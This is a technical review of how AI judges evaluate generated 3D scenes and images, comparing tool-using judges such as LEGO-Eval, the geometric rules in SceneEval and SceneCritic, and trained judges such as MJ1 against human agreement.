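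Point-LLM may have had a different problem. Kang and colleagues thinned the point clouds evenly to fit the model's input limit, which would leave very few points on a pencil or a cup.

These explanations could both be true, but they call for different fixes. If the problem is too much correct information, the judge needs help selecting from it, whereas detector errors call for a better detector or an indication that the detector may be wrong. Kang and colleagues could have tested which explanation holds by drawing boxes from the objects' true positions, but they didn't report such a test.

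### One constraint in five steps

LEGO-Eval uses the same kind of model as the plain judge but has it choose what to look at. Kang and colleagues illustrate the method with the constraint "the cup is on the red table".

The judge first splits the description into constraints and labels each one as floor layout, material selection, object selection or object placement. The cup constraint falls under object placement. The judge also rewrites each constraint so that it can be understood alone. For example, "the bed is white" might become "the bed in the room with the red floor is white".

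Next, the judge plans which tools to call and in what order. It has to find the table and confirm that it is red before checking the cup's position, so the plan is a graph in which some calls depend on others. If the judge already identified the red table while checking an earlier constraint, it reuses that result.

The judge then chooses which objects each tool should examine. One tool returns a list of everything in the room, with identifiers such as "table-0 (bedroom 1)", and the judge picks the tables and the cup from it. It is instructed to consider related names, so it might also check a mug. This step makes localisation much easier. The plain judge has to search four images for a cup that may be a few pixels wide, whereas LEGO-Eval picks the cup from a list and then requests a picture of it.

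The judge uses the results to decide whether the constraint holds. It might look at a close-up of each table to find the red one, then at a picture showing only that table and the cup. It returns true or false with a short explanation that includes the objects' identifiers, and passes this on to later checks. This saves work, but choosing the wrong table early can make several later verdicts wrong.

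Finally, the judge combines the verdicts. The scene passes only if every constraint does.

Splitting the description into constraints automatically seems to work well enough. When Kang and colleagues replaced the annotators' constraints with ones that GPT-4.1 extracted, the share of scenes that passed changed by at most 2 percentage points for each of four room-building methods, and the share of constraints that passed changed by at most 3. These are changes in overall rates, so verdicts on individual scenes could have changed more.

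### The 21 tools

Eight tools produce pictures from the simulator that runs the scene. They can show the whole scene or one room from above, centre an object in the frame, or render an object from several angles. One shows a wall after removing the furniture in front of it. Another hides everything except the chosen objects, walls, doors or windows, so nothing else can block the view of how they are arranged.

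Ten tools look things up in the scene graph. Rooms, walls, doors, windows and objects each have one tool that lists them and another that gets their details. The remaining three tools use a VLM to turn pictures into text. One names an object, one describes its colour, shape and material, and one checks a particular property.

Pictures and lookups each account for about 40% of the judge's tool calls overall, but the mix depends on the constraint. The judge uses only pictures and lookups for floor layout, while 40% of its calls for the choice of objects are to the tools that describe pictures.

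### How much agreement improves

LEGO-Eval agreed with people much more often than the plain judges, even with a small model.

| Model used in LEGO-Eval | Scene F1 | Scene kappa | Constraint F1 | Constraint kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

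Qwen3-VL-8B with tools had a scene kappa of 0.38, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 without tools all scored about 0.05. The choice of model still matters, since replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with GPT-4.1 raised the kappa by another 0.25.

The tools also changed the kind of mistake the judge makes. The plain judges were too strict, but LEGO-Eval's constraint-level scores with GPT-4.1 are consistent with a judge that accepts about 95% of satisfied constraints but rejects only about two-thirds of broken ones. This estimate assumes that a quarter of all constraints are broken, which follows if the violating half of the scenes break about half of theirs. The judge would then agree with people on 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.67 × 0.25 = 88% of constraints. Chance agreement would be about 65%, so kappa would be 0.23 / 0.35, or about 0.66, which matches the published value. The implied 12% error rate also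 matches the judge's 119 errors on roughly 960 constraints.

The published whole-scene scores are consistent with a judge that passes about 68% of perfect scenes and fails about 95% of violating ones. The judge does better at failing bad scenes than at finding individual faults because it needs to detect only one fault per scene, and LEGO's violating scenes have several. Scenes with a single fault would be harder, and if the judge has a one-in-three chance of missing that fault, it could wrongly pass a fair number of them.

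LEGO-Eval reduced identification errors by 65%, attribute errors by 69% and spatial errors by 74%. Identification errors are still the most common of the three types, making up 53 of the 119 remaining errors, even though the judge can choose from a list of everything in the room.

Some of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the tools. LEGO-Eval's prompts include instructions to accept any reasonable shade of brown as brown and to remember that lighting can make a white object look bluish. These instructions would help any judge that is too strict. Kang and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain remains without them.

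### Which tools matter

Kang and colleagues switched off groups of tools to see what each contributed, keeping only the tools that list what is in the scene.

| Tools switched off | Change in scene F1 | Change in constraint F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of pictures | −0.04 | −1.02 |
| Text lookups | −5.05 | −2.65 |
| Text lookups and descriptions | −6.46 | −2.81 |
| Pictures and descriptions | −24.90 | −5.34 |

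Their numbers don't support their conclusions that every type is indispensable and that losing the text lookups did the most damage. Removing the tools that describe pictures barely changed the scene-level result, and removing those tools together with the pictures hurt performance about five times as much as removing the text lookups.

If the changes are in percentage points, a judge with only the picture tools would have a scene F1 of about 0.75, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4.1 when it saw four fixed images. Much of LEGO-Eval's advantage therefore seems to come from pictures that show the right things from the right place.

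The ablation also supports the idea that selecting information matters. Without pictures, LEGO-Eval would still have a scene F1 of about 0.56. GPT-4.1, also without pictures, scored 0.37 when it read the whole scene graph at once. If the ablation used GPT-4.1 as well, the main difference was that LEGO-Eval looked up the facts for each constraint separately. This is better evidence for Kang and colleagues' explanation than the detector experiment, because both versions had correct information.

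The judge doesn't have to plan its tool calls exactly as a person would. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B's choice of tools matched the annotators' with an F1 of only 0.62, yet its scene-level verdicts had an F1 of 0.69. Gemma3-27B matched the annotators' choices less closely (0.50), and its verdicts were worse (0.61). Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that planning affects accuracy more than the choice of tool arguments does, but they compared only three models, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

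### Rooms that programs built

LEGO's test scenes give LEGO-Eval one advantage, because the annotators made each scene match or violate its description by editing the same scene data that the tools read. Unedited rooms give a fairer test. Kang and colleagues ran LEGO-Eval on the 100 rooms from five programs that three undergraduates had checked, and compared its verdicts with the undergraduates' majority view. The undergraduates had both images and the scene graph.

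| Program | Constraints met, people | Constraints met, LEGO-Eval | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-Design | 29.3% | 31.4% | 89.8% | 0.76 |
| Holodeck | 55.9% | 57.4% | 82.1% | 0.64 |
| LayoutVLM | 56.9% | 61.7% | 77.7% | 0.54 |
| MANSION | 52.7% | 59.6% | 76.5% | 0.53 |
| LayoutGPT | 54.8% | 55.9% | 72.6% | 0.45 |

(The kappas follow from the other columns, assuming that the percentages pool all constraints.)

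I-Design's rooms were probably easiest to judge because they had so many obvious faults. LEGO-Eval found that, on the full benchmark, they met only 11% of the constraints on the choice of objects and 4% of those on placement. The judge can tell from the list of objects if a cup is missing.

LEGO-Eval was more lenient than the undergraduates for all five programs, which fits the estimate that it wrongly accepts more constraints than it wrongly rejects. It passed 10 of the 100 rooms, while the undergraduates passed 7.

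LEGO-Eval's average agreement was about 80%, close to the 80.3% rate at which the undergraduates agreed with one another, but a typical person would probably do better. If 80.3% is the average over pairs of evaluators, all three agreed on about 70% of constraints. On the other 30%, two of the three were in the majority, so an evaluator sided with the majority about 90% of the time on average (0.70 + 0.30 × 2/3). Counting an evaluator's own vote towards that majority inflates the 90% somewhat, but probably not by the full ten points.

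LEGO-Eval is also slow, taking about two hours for one run over the benchmark, or 55 seconds per description. That is acceptable for comparing a few programs, but it would be a serious problem in training, where a model may need grades for many thousands of scenes. The method also handles only square and rectangular rooms.

Its biggest limitation is that it needs the AI2-THOR simulator to produce its pictures. Without the simulator, only the text tools can run, and the ablation suggests that whole-scene F1 would then fall by about 25 points. Photographs and images from image generators come with neither a simulator nor a scene graph.

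### Tools for ordinary images

A judge that has only a picture can run other vision models on it to measure what the judge has trouble seeing. *GenSpace*, a benchmark for image generators, uses several such models to rebuild the 3D geometry of a picture, and reports closer agreement with people than general VLM judges achieve. *SpatialReward* splits a prompt into objects, attributes and positions, then checks them with specialised detectors.

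Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*, argue that a fixed routine like that of *SpatialReward* copes badly with unfamiliar requests. Their judge, Spatial Critic, breaks a prompt into claims and plans tool calls only for those it is unsure about. If a prompt asks for a palm tree in front of a blue beach umbrella, it checks that both objects are present, that the umbrella is blue, and which object is nearer to the camera. For a common relation such as "in front of", it follows a set recipe of outlining both objects and comparing their estimated depths. For less common ones, such as two of three dogs facing a fountain, it makes its own plan from a catalogue of tools for finding, counting and outlining objects and for estimating depth and orientation. It then combines the measurements with its own visual assessment and picks the image that fits the prompt better.

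Being selective about tool calls matters. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) warns that both redundant and missing calls in a chain can lead to wrong answers. Tan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 4,389 pairs of images, rewarding correct choices and penalising long outputs.

They tested it on 5,572 further pairs. In each pair, one image matched the prompt and the other was meant to violate one requirement. Human annotators checked every pair and removed those that failed. These are the percentages of pairs on which each judge chose the right image:

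| Type of requirement | Qwen3-VL-8B, no tools | With tools | With tools and training | Qwen3-VL-30B, no tools | With tools | Gemini 3.8 Flash, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 84.9 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| Attributes | 89.5 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Position in the image | 48.1 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 97.5 |
| Depth | 58.3 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
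| Orientation | 67.4 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 87.0 |
| Occlusion | 67.7 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |

The overall scores understate how much the tools help. The published percentages imply that about 85% of the pairs concern attributes, the presence of objects or 3D pose, on which Qwen3-VL-8B already did fairly well without tools. On the other ten types together, tools raised its score from about 70% to 88%, and training raised it only slightly further, to 90%.

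But the tools helped the stronger model less. On the same ten types, Qwen3-VL-30B rose from about 84% to 91% with tools, though it did slightly worse on occlusion. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached about 93% without them. Tan and colleagues didn't give Gemini the tools, so it isn't clear whether they would help the best models, but those models have little room to improve on this test.

The limited gain makes sense, because Spatial Critic's tools only measure the image the model already sees. LEGO-Eval's tools add new evidence, such as a close-up of a cup that was three pixels wide or a view behind a wardrobe. A stronger model may no longer need a separate depth estimate, but it would still need another view to see what is behind the wardrobe.

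The test is also easier than LEGO because the judge picks the better of two images, usually only one requirement differs, and a large VLM had already filtered out pairs in which it couldn't confirm the violation. Tan and colleagues don't report how often human raters agreed with each other, so 95.1% can't be compared with a human ceiling. They also didn't test Spatial Critic on furnished 3D rooms. The closest evidence for those is Kang and colleagues' experiment with Grounding DINO, LASER and Point-LLM, in which the judge received the tools' output whether it needed it or not, and made more errors.

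Spatial Critic did help choose among several images generated from one prompt. Selecting with it raised an image generator's score on a spatial benchmark from 70.8% to 74.4%, while selecting with GLM-5.3-Flash, a plain VLM with 320 billion parameters, raised it to 71.8%. Using Spatial Critic as a training signal raised the same generator's average over seven benchmark scores from 78.4 to 81.9, whereas using *SpatialReward* lowered it to 77.4. Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, graded the results in these experiments, so they don't show that people would have seen the same improvements.

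Using tools adds modest overhead for a judge. In one example, training cut the judge's output from 67 tokens to 49 and its running time by 35%. Both the trained and untrained versions used tools, so this comparison doesn't show how much slower either is than a judge without them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when a tool fails or returns nothing.

### Scene graphs as a checklist

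*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the long descriptions that VLMs write for people who can't see a picture. It grades each description by comparing it with one that an expert wrote, without using the picture.

PoSh turns the model's text and the expert's text into scene graphs and uses each graph as a checklist for the other text. Suppose the model's text says that the man in the centre of a painting is pouring water, while the expert's says that the man on the right is. Since there are several men, PoSh first finds a phrase that identifies the central one, such as "the man in blue robes". It then uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to rate how clearly the expert's text describes him as pouring water, from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit). A low score indicates a mistake. PoSh also checks the model's text for each item in the expert's graph, where low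 scores indicate omissions. The final scores are averages over all the items.

To test this, 24 art history students judged descriptions of 100 artworks from the US National Gallery of Art. The table shows how closely the graders' scores matched the students' 600 pairwise comparisons. The first three columns are rank correlations, and the last is the share of pairs on which the grader made the same choice as the students, including ties.

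| Grader | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality | Same choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoSh | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, expert text | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, expert text and image | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5, image | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 69.2% |
| GPT-5, expert text and image | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 67.2% |

Extra information again made little difference. GPT-5 did about as well with the image alone as with the image and the expert's text. Breaking the task into questions helped much more. PoSh's correlation on overall quality was double that of Qwen3-32B, although both worked from the same two texts and PoSh used a model less than half the size.

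PoSh's lead over GPT-5 is less convincing. PoSh was clearly better at finding omissions, but GPT-5 with the image was better at finding mistakes. PoSh's lead of 1.5 percentage points on overall quality amounts to 9 of the 600 pairs. The students agreed with each other only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for overall quality, so no grader could have matched them very closely.

PoSh also did less well on ordinary pictures from the web. On 5,599 pairs from another benchmark, CapArena, it agreed with people 59.2% of the time, compared with 58.7% for choosing by length alone. Ananthram and colleagues note that these pictures are much simpler, and that PoSh beat the strongest open model at ranking systems on the subset of pictures with three or more people. A long checklist is probably most useful when there are many details to mix up.

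PoSh grades a description in about two seconds on a single H100 graphics processor, while a student needed 18 minutes to mark one in detail. But someone has to write the expert description first, so a person has already found every object and worked out who is doing what before PoSh starts grading.

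## When can the answer be computed from the scene instead?

LEGO-Eval looks up facts in the file that describes a 3D room, but a VLM still makes the final judgment. For many spatial constraints, a program could make it instead. If the file contains the positions and sizes of a chair and a desk, the program can use simple arithmetic to calculate the distance between them, and the result will be the same every time and from every viewpoint. Someone still has to decide which object is the chair and what distance counts as "next to".

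### What SceneEval leaves to the VLM

Tam, Pun and colleagues (2025) built *SceneEval*, an evaluator that uses geometry wherever possible and a VLM, GPT-4o, only where they thought it necessary. It needs the description as a structured list of entries, such as "exactly one mirror facing an exercise bike".

Tam and colleagues use GPT-4o to match each object to a category in the description, based on a close-up of that object alone, because the labels in the scene file may be missing or wrong. Checking "two chairs" then only requires counting. For attributes, GPT-4o receives a front view of the object and another view of it beside a human figure 170 cm tall, which helps it judge words like "tall". For relations, GPT-4o matches the wording to a fixed list of 13 relations between objects and 10 between an object and the room. Geometric rules are then used to check whether the relation holds.

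SceneEval also checks things that descriptions rarely mention, such as collisions, support, and whether a person could walk through the room. *SceneSmith* (2026), which generates rooms for simulators, uses several of SceneEval's measures. But a single geometric measure can be misleading. LayoutGPT had the fewest colliding objects of the six programs that Tam and colleagues tested, but 72% of its objects were outside the room.

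### A table at the foot of the bed

If a description asks for a table at the foot of the bed, GPT-4o identifies both objects from their close-ups and translates "at the foot of" into two relations, "on the front side of" and "next to". The rest is calculated using rules in the supplement to *SceneEval*.

To test whether a table is "on the front side of" a bed, the program draws a box around each object and enlarges the bed's box by 25% in each dimension to allow for slight misalignment. It then samples points inside the table's box. The relation holds if at least half of them lie in front of the bed.

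For "next to", the program measures the shortest distance *d* between the two objects. The score is 1 up to half a metre, then falls along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres:

score = exp(−(*d* − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

The threshold is again 0.5, which the score reaches at about 79 cm. The rule therefore accepts a table 75 cm from the bed, although the nominal limit is 50 cm. By the same calculation, "near" covers distances from about 21 to 179 cm, so a table 60 cm away is both "next to" and "near" the bed.

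To check whether a chair is "facing" a desk, the program casts rays from points in the chair's box in the direction of the chair's front. If no ray hits the desk, the relation fails. Otherwise, the score depends on the angle between the chair's front direction and the direction to the average point hit, and drops to zero at 30 degrees.

These rules are easy to inspect and correct, but boxes only roughly match the shapes of objects. The box around an L-shaped sofa includes the empty corner, so a coffee table there would count as inside the sofa rather than in front of it.

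### Agreement with people

Tam and colleagues checked SceneEval against their own verdicts on 500 generated scenes, then against those of ten participants on 125 scenes. They also repeated the first check with a much smaller VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Requirement | Agreement with authors | Kappa with authors | Agreement with participants | Kappa with participants | Kappa with authors, using Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
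| Object counts | 89.8% | 0.75 | 89.5% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Attributes | 83.5% | 0.56 | 89.9% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Relations between objects | 94.6% | 0.72 | 91.7% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Relations to walls, floors and other parts of the room | 94.1% | 0.77 | 88.1% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The kappas for counts and attributes were about the same for the authors and the participants, but the participants' kappas for relations were clearly lower. The likely reason is that the authors had written the definitions of the relations, while the participants presumably used the words in their own way. This isn't certain, because the two sets of scenes also differed.

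The results with Qwen show that computing the answer doesn't remove the problem of localisation. The kappas for relations fell by about 0.3 even though the geometric rules were the same. Many errors must therefore arise before those rules are applied, when the VLM identifies objects or translates the wording. Agreement on individual requirements depended heavily on the model, although the broad trends held with Qwen, and Tam and colleagues conclude that SceneEval is "not overly dependent on any single model".

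The percentages for relations are also high in large part because the programs often failed. Agreement of 94.6% with a kappa of 0.72 implies that only about 11% of the relations between objects held, so an evaluator that failed every relation would have agreed with the authors about 89% of the time. Many of the failures were probably easy to detect, too. A program that never put a lamp in the room fails every relation involving the lamp, and none of the six programs met more than 36% of the requirements for object counts.

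### Why SceneEval did badly on LEGO

When Kang and colleagues ran SceneEval with GPT-4o on LEGO, its kappa was only 0.15 for whole scenes and 0.12 for single constraints. LEGO is a harder test of relations because half of its scenes contain everything the description asks for, so SceneEval can't do well just by detecting missing furniture. It also has to recognise when a relation holds, using definitions that LEGO's annotators didn't follow when they arranged the rooms.

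Kang and colleagues criticise the rigid rules for words such as "beside". Words such as "left" may be a bigger problem, because SceneEval measures sides in an object's own frame, whereas LEGO's annotators wrote from a stated viewpoint, such as "facing the fridge". The two conventions can give opposite answers, because the fridge's own right side is on the left of a person facing it.

SceneEval couldn't assess 41% of LEGO's constraints because they fell outside its fixed list, which doesn't cover a window on an orange wall or a table that is closer to the chair than to the bed. Kang and colleagues left such constraints out of this comparison, so the missing constraints don't explain the kappa of 0.12. But they could have lowered the kappa for whole scenes if a scene's label still depended on them, because SceneEval would pass a scene whose only fault was one it couldn't check.

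Some of these omissions would be easy to fix. Checking whether the table is closer to the chair than to the bed only requires comparing two distances, but SceneEval's list doesn't include that relation. Identifying the objects correctly is harder. For example, SceneEval mistook a painting for a laptop. Kang and colleagues don't report how much each cause contributed.

### Learning what rooms usually look like

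SceneEval does not check the common-sense expectations that people leave out of descriptions, such as a bookshelf standing against a wall. Tam and colleagues explain that these expectations are hard to define because some people use a bookshelf to divide a room. SceneCritic, the rule-based evaluator that Sengupta and colleagues compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, derives them from statistics.

The statistics cover 79 object categories and come from 6,813 professionally designed scenes in 3D-FRONT, 1,511 scans of real interiors in ScanNet, and 61,530 annotated images in Visual Genome. Sengupta and colleagues used all three collections to count which objects appear together. They took typical sizes from 3D-FRONT and ScanNet, and the directions objects usually face from 3D-FRONT alone.

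SceneCritic then compares a layout with these statistics:

- **Size.** Suppose the middle 90% of nightstands are 40 to 60 cm wide. A nightstand gets full marks for a width of 35 to 65 cm, half marks for anything else between 20 and 120 cm, and none beyond that. Height and depth work the same way, and the worst of the three results counts.
- **Co-occurrence.** SceneCritic takes the probability of finding a nightstand where there is a bed, and of finding a bed where there is a nightstand, and uses the larger. If it is at least 0.7, the two objects must be within 2 metres of each other. If it is between 0.2 and 0.7, they must be within 3.5 metres.
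- **Orientation.** An object can have its back to the nearest wall, face the centre of the room, or face another object that it usually faces. It gets full marks if it is within 75 degrees of any direction that applies to its category, and half marks within 150 degrees.
- **Overlap.** A pair of objects fails if their outlines on the floor plan overlap by more than 20 cm.

It also checks that every requested object is present. The scores depend on how collisions are counted. The overlap score is the share of object pairs that don't collide. If ten objects collided in five separate pairs, only five of the 45 possible pairs would fail, and the score would be 89%. SceneEval reports the share of objects in a collision, which would be 100% for the same room.

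The orientation scores are harder to explain. Under the published rule, an object facing one of four perpendicular directions at random would earn at least half marks on average, yet LayoutGPT with Qwen scored only 16.8 out of 100. Either most of its furniture was systematically turned the wrong way, or the evaluator and the layouts disagreed about which side of an object is the front. A program that has the wrong side as the front will repeat the mistake in every room without any sign of uncertainty.

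### Typical rooms and correct rooms

SceneCritic doesn't check whether a room has the spatial relations its description asks for. If a description puts the desk far from the chair, SceneCritic may lower the score of a room that follows it, because that layout is unusual. It may also give a high score to a typical bedroom in which the blue chair is on the wrong side of the bed.

Some real furniture would lose marks because the size limits exclude a tenth of the observed objects on each dimension. If width, height and depth varied independently, about 27% of objects would fall outside at least one of the three ranges, although some of these would still pass because of the 5 cm margin.

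The thresholds are also conventions. Sengupta and colleagues chose them partly by how well rooms from ProcTHOR scored, assuming that its layouts are accurate. But a program generated those rooms too, so the thresholds favour layouts like the ones it produces.

SceneCritic agreed closely with people in Sengupta and colleagues' study, but this doesn't answer the objection because the annotators, like SceneCritic, judged general plausibility, not whether a room met a detailed description. SceneCritic is still useful for finding a wardrobe the size of a shoebox or a bed that blocks a desk. For unusual requests, a low score is better treated as a reason to look at the room than as proof of a fault. SceneCritic's coverage is also limited, as it has statistics for 79 object categories, while LEGO's scenes contain 812 types of object.

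### Words without a single meaning

"The ball is to the left of the car" can mean the car's own left or the viewer's. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) calls these the intrinsic and relative frames of reference and distinguishes both from an absolute frame, which depends on neither the car nor the viewer.

People don't use one frame consistently. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), 78% of the 198 correct left/right photo captions involving people used the viewer's frame, 16% used the object's own, and the rest were true in both. The object's own frame was even less common in captions that didn't involve people. *Rel3D* (2020), which collected human judgments about objects in 3D, found that the choice of frame depends on both the object and the relation.

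A programmer can resolve the ambiguity by choosing a precise definition for each spatial term. *Spatial Reasoner* (2025), a software library for spatial relations, does this but warns that its definitions "may not correspond to everyday usage". A better solution is to state the viewpoint in the description, as LEGO's annotators did, and make the rule use it. For "next to", the description would have to give a distance.

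Style and material are harder to compute because coordinates contain no information about them. A scene file may name a material, but no formula establishes that a sofa looks "modern". SceneEval relies entirely on the VLM for attributes, and its agreement with the authors was lowest on them.

### When geometry can't settle a physical check

Even contact between objects can require judgment. *GREP* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mirror 0.8 millimetres from a wall, which a strict contact rule would treat as floating. A small tolerance fixes that case, but it doesn't distinguish a sofa resting on a rug as intended from a table that has sunk into the rug.

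Their evaluator therefore uses geometry to decide only the clear physical cases. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the others, along with style and ease of use, and can request measurements and new views. The full evaluator agreed with the majority of five annotators on 13 of 15 pairs of scenes (86.7%), while its physical score alone agreed on 8 (53.3%). A VLM given only an overall view averaged 62.2% agreement over three runs.

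These percentages are rough because they come from 15 pairs drawn from six scenes. The physical score also tied on some pairs, so part of its weakness was that it predicted no preference for them. Using a VLM also brings back some randomness. When Cao and colleagues graded 12 scenes five times each, the overall score had a median standard deviation of 2.9 points out of 100.

### Images without a scene file

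For an ordinary photograph or video, a program must estimate the geometry before it can apply any rule. Long, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Right Is Not Being Right*, had AI agents rebuild 30 real rooms from walkthrough videos, then scored their accuracy against laser scans on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, scored 51.4, while a conventional dense reconstruction from the same videos scored 75.9. Furniture placement was the weakest part for all three main models.

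Size is a particular problem because it can't be determined from images without an object of known size. When Long and colleagues enlarged scenes and their cameras together by 25%, the rendered images stayed the same but the geometric score fell by 58.5 points. In the rooms rebuilt from video, the median scale error ranged from 4.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 10.4% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

A 10% error in scale would turn a real gap of 75 cm into 82 cm, enough to change whether SceneEval counts two objects as "next to" each other. It wouldn't change which of two chairs is closer to the desk, because it stretches both distances by the same proportion. Errors in placement could change which chair is closer, and correcting the scale removed only a small part of the agents' shortfall. Rules that depend on contact are the most sensitive to error, since SceneEval counts a painting as "on the wall" only if the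 gap is no more than about 2 cm.

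## Can judges be trained to check the image?

Most pictures come without reliable coordinates, so the judge has to read the image itself. Developers have tried to train judges to do this better, usually on pairs of outputs labeled to show which one people preferred.

### Learning from preferences

In the simplest method, the judge gives each output a score. The difference between the scores is then converted into a probability that people prefer the first output:

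P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2)))

If people chose output 1, training minimises −log P. This raises output 1's score relative to output 2's, with a gradient of size 1 − P. A pair the judge already gets right with 95% confidence therefore has little effect (0.05), while an undecided pair has ten times as much (0.5).

Nothing in the formula refers to the image. Suppose people prefer the more detailed answer in 68% of pairs, as they did in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The judge can begin by learning to favour detail, which is easier than checking facts. Once it gives the more detailed answer a probability of 0.68, the training updates for and against detail cancel out, because 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.32 × 0.68. To improve further, it has to use something else, which could be the image or another feature of the text, such as a confident tone.

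Many newer judges write out their reasoning and are trained with reinforcement learning. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several written verdicts on the same case, rewards the correct ones, and makes verdicts with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the final choice, a judge that misdescribes the image but picks the right answer still receives the full reward.

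LLaVA-Critic, an early trained judge, had 7 billion parameters and learned from about 113,000 examples. In results collected by Park and colleagues, its scores on Chen and colleagues' benchmark had a correlation of 0.31 with people's scores. The correlation was 0.21 for Prometheus-V, another trained judge, and 0.44 for GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. LLaVA-Critic came closer to GPT-4o on pairs without ties (68.9% against 73.6%). Park and colleagues warn that LLaVA-Critic's training data may overlap with the benchmark.

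### MJ1: describe first, score last

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, cite evidence that VLMs pay less attention to an image as they write more text. A score at the end of a long justification may then depend very little on the picture. Their judge, MJ1, describes the images before doing anything else. Suppose it compares two answers about a photograph of a red chair, and answer A calls the chair blue. MJ1 works in a fixed order:

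1. It describes what the image shows ("the chair is red").
2. It lists the claims in each answer ("A: the chair is blue").
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its description.
4. It compares the answers on criteria such as accuracy and completeness.
5. It scores each answer from 1 to 10, with no ties.

Kumar and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. They trained it first to imitate worked examples and then with GRPO. The GRPO reward was up to 0.2 for following the format, 1 for choosing the answer people preferred, and 1 for consistency.

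To test consistency, the training program swaps the two answers, swaps the labels in the judge's notes from the first three steps, and has the judge redo only the last two steps. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same answer. Without this reward, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was right equally often. That bias alone limits accuracy to 83%, because a judge that picks the first answer two-thirds of the time must be wrong in at least a sixth of cases. With the reward, the model chose the first and second answers almost equally often.

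The consistency reward is a good remedy for order bias, but it doesn't check whether the judge read the image correctly. If MJ1 misreads the chair as blue, that mistake stays in its notes, so it can prefer the wrong answer in both orders and still earn the point. A consistent wrong verdict earns as much as a correct one that changes when the answers are swapped. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle write coherent notes unrelated to the image, though they think this would be difficult.

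These are the percentages of pairs on which judges agreed with people on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs for each task:

| Judge | Text-to-image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, before training | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
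| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

A gain of 18.5 points is large, especially for a model this cheap to run. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about 30 pairs in 4,000, which could be due to chance, and Gemini was ahead on two of the four tasks.

It is much less clear that the fixed order of steps produced the gain. When Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model the five-step prompt, its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 editing pairs and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs. The rest of the improvement came with training on about 70,000 examples chosen to match the benchmark's subjects. The paper doesn't report results for a model trained on the same examples without the five steps or without the consistency reward, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

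The paper also does not test whether training makes the judge rely more on the image. Kumar and colleagues replaced the images with blank squares or with images from other cases, and accuracy fell to around chance, but they used the untrained model. In image editing, the images are also what is being compared, so any judge would have to guess without them.

### Answers that differ in one visual fact

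Park and colleagues changed the training data so that judges can no longer identify the correct answer by how well it is written. They start with a question about an image and an answer they have checked against the known solution. A strong model such as GPT-5 lists three to six relevant details visible in the image, including colours, counts and positions. It then writes two worse answers in the same format. Each changes a visual detail, but one keeps the reasoning plausible and the other breaks it.

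The judge has to rank the correct answer first, the one with only a visual error second, and the one with both errors last. It earns a reward of 1 for the right order and loses a third for each swap of adjacent answers needed to correct the order. This encourages the judge to penalise visual errors, but fairly weakly, because swapping the correct answer with the one that has only a visual error loses a third of the reward, the same as swapping the two wrong answers.

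Training on about 3,000 such sets reduced how often Flex-Judge-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer on isolated visual errors, from 23.5% of cases to 14.3%. Failures in which the judge could answer the visual question when asked directly fell by 46% (from 14.1% of cases to 7.6%), while those in which it couldn't fell by 29% (from 9.4% to 6.7%). Training therefore seems to have helped the judge use what it could already see more than it improved its vision. The test answers were altered in much the same way as the training answers, so this is the most favourable test for the method.

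Agreement with people on Chen and colleagues' benchmark improved less:

| Judge | Correlation of scores | Same choice, ties allowed | Same choice, no ties | Ranking distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 0.404 | 51.4% | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| After training | 0.466 | 52.0% | 64.5% | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.419 | 54.3% | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| After training | 0.457 | 55.4% | 69.1% | 0.444 |

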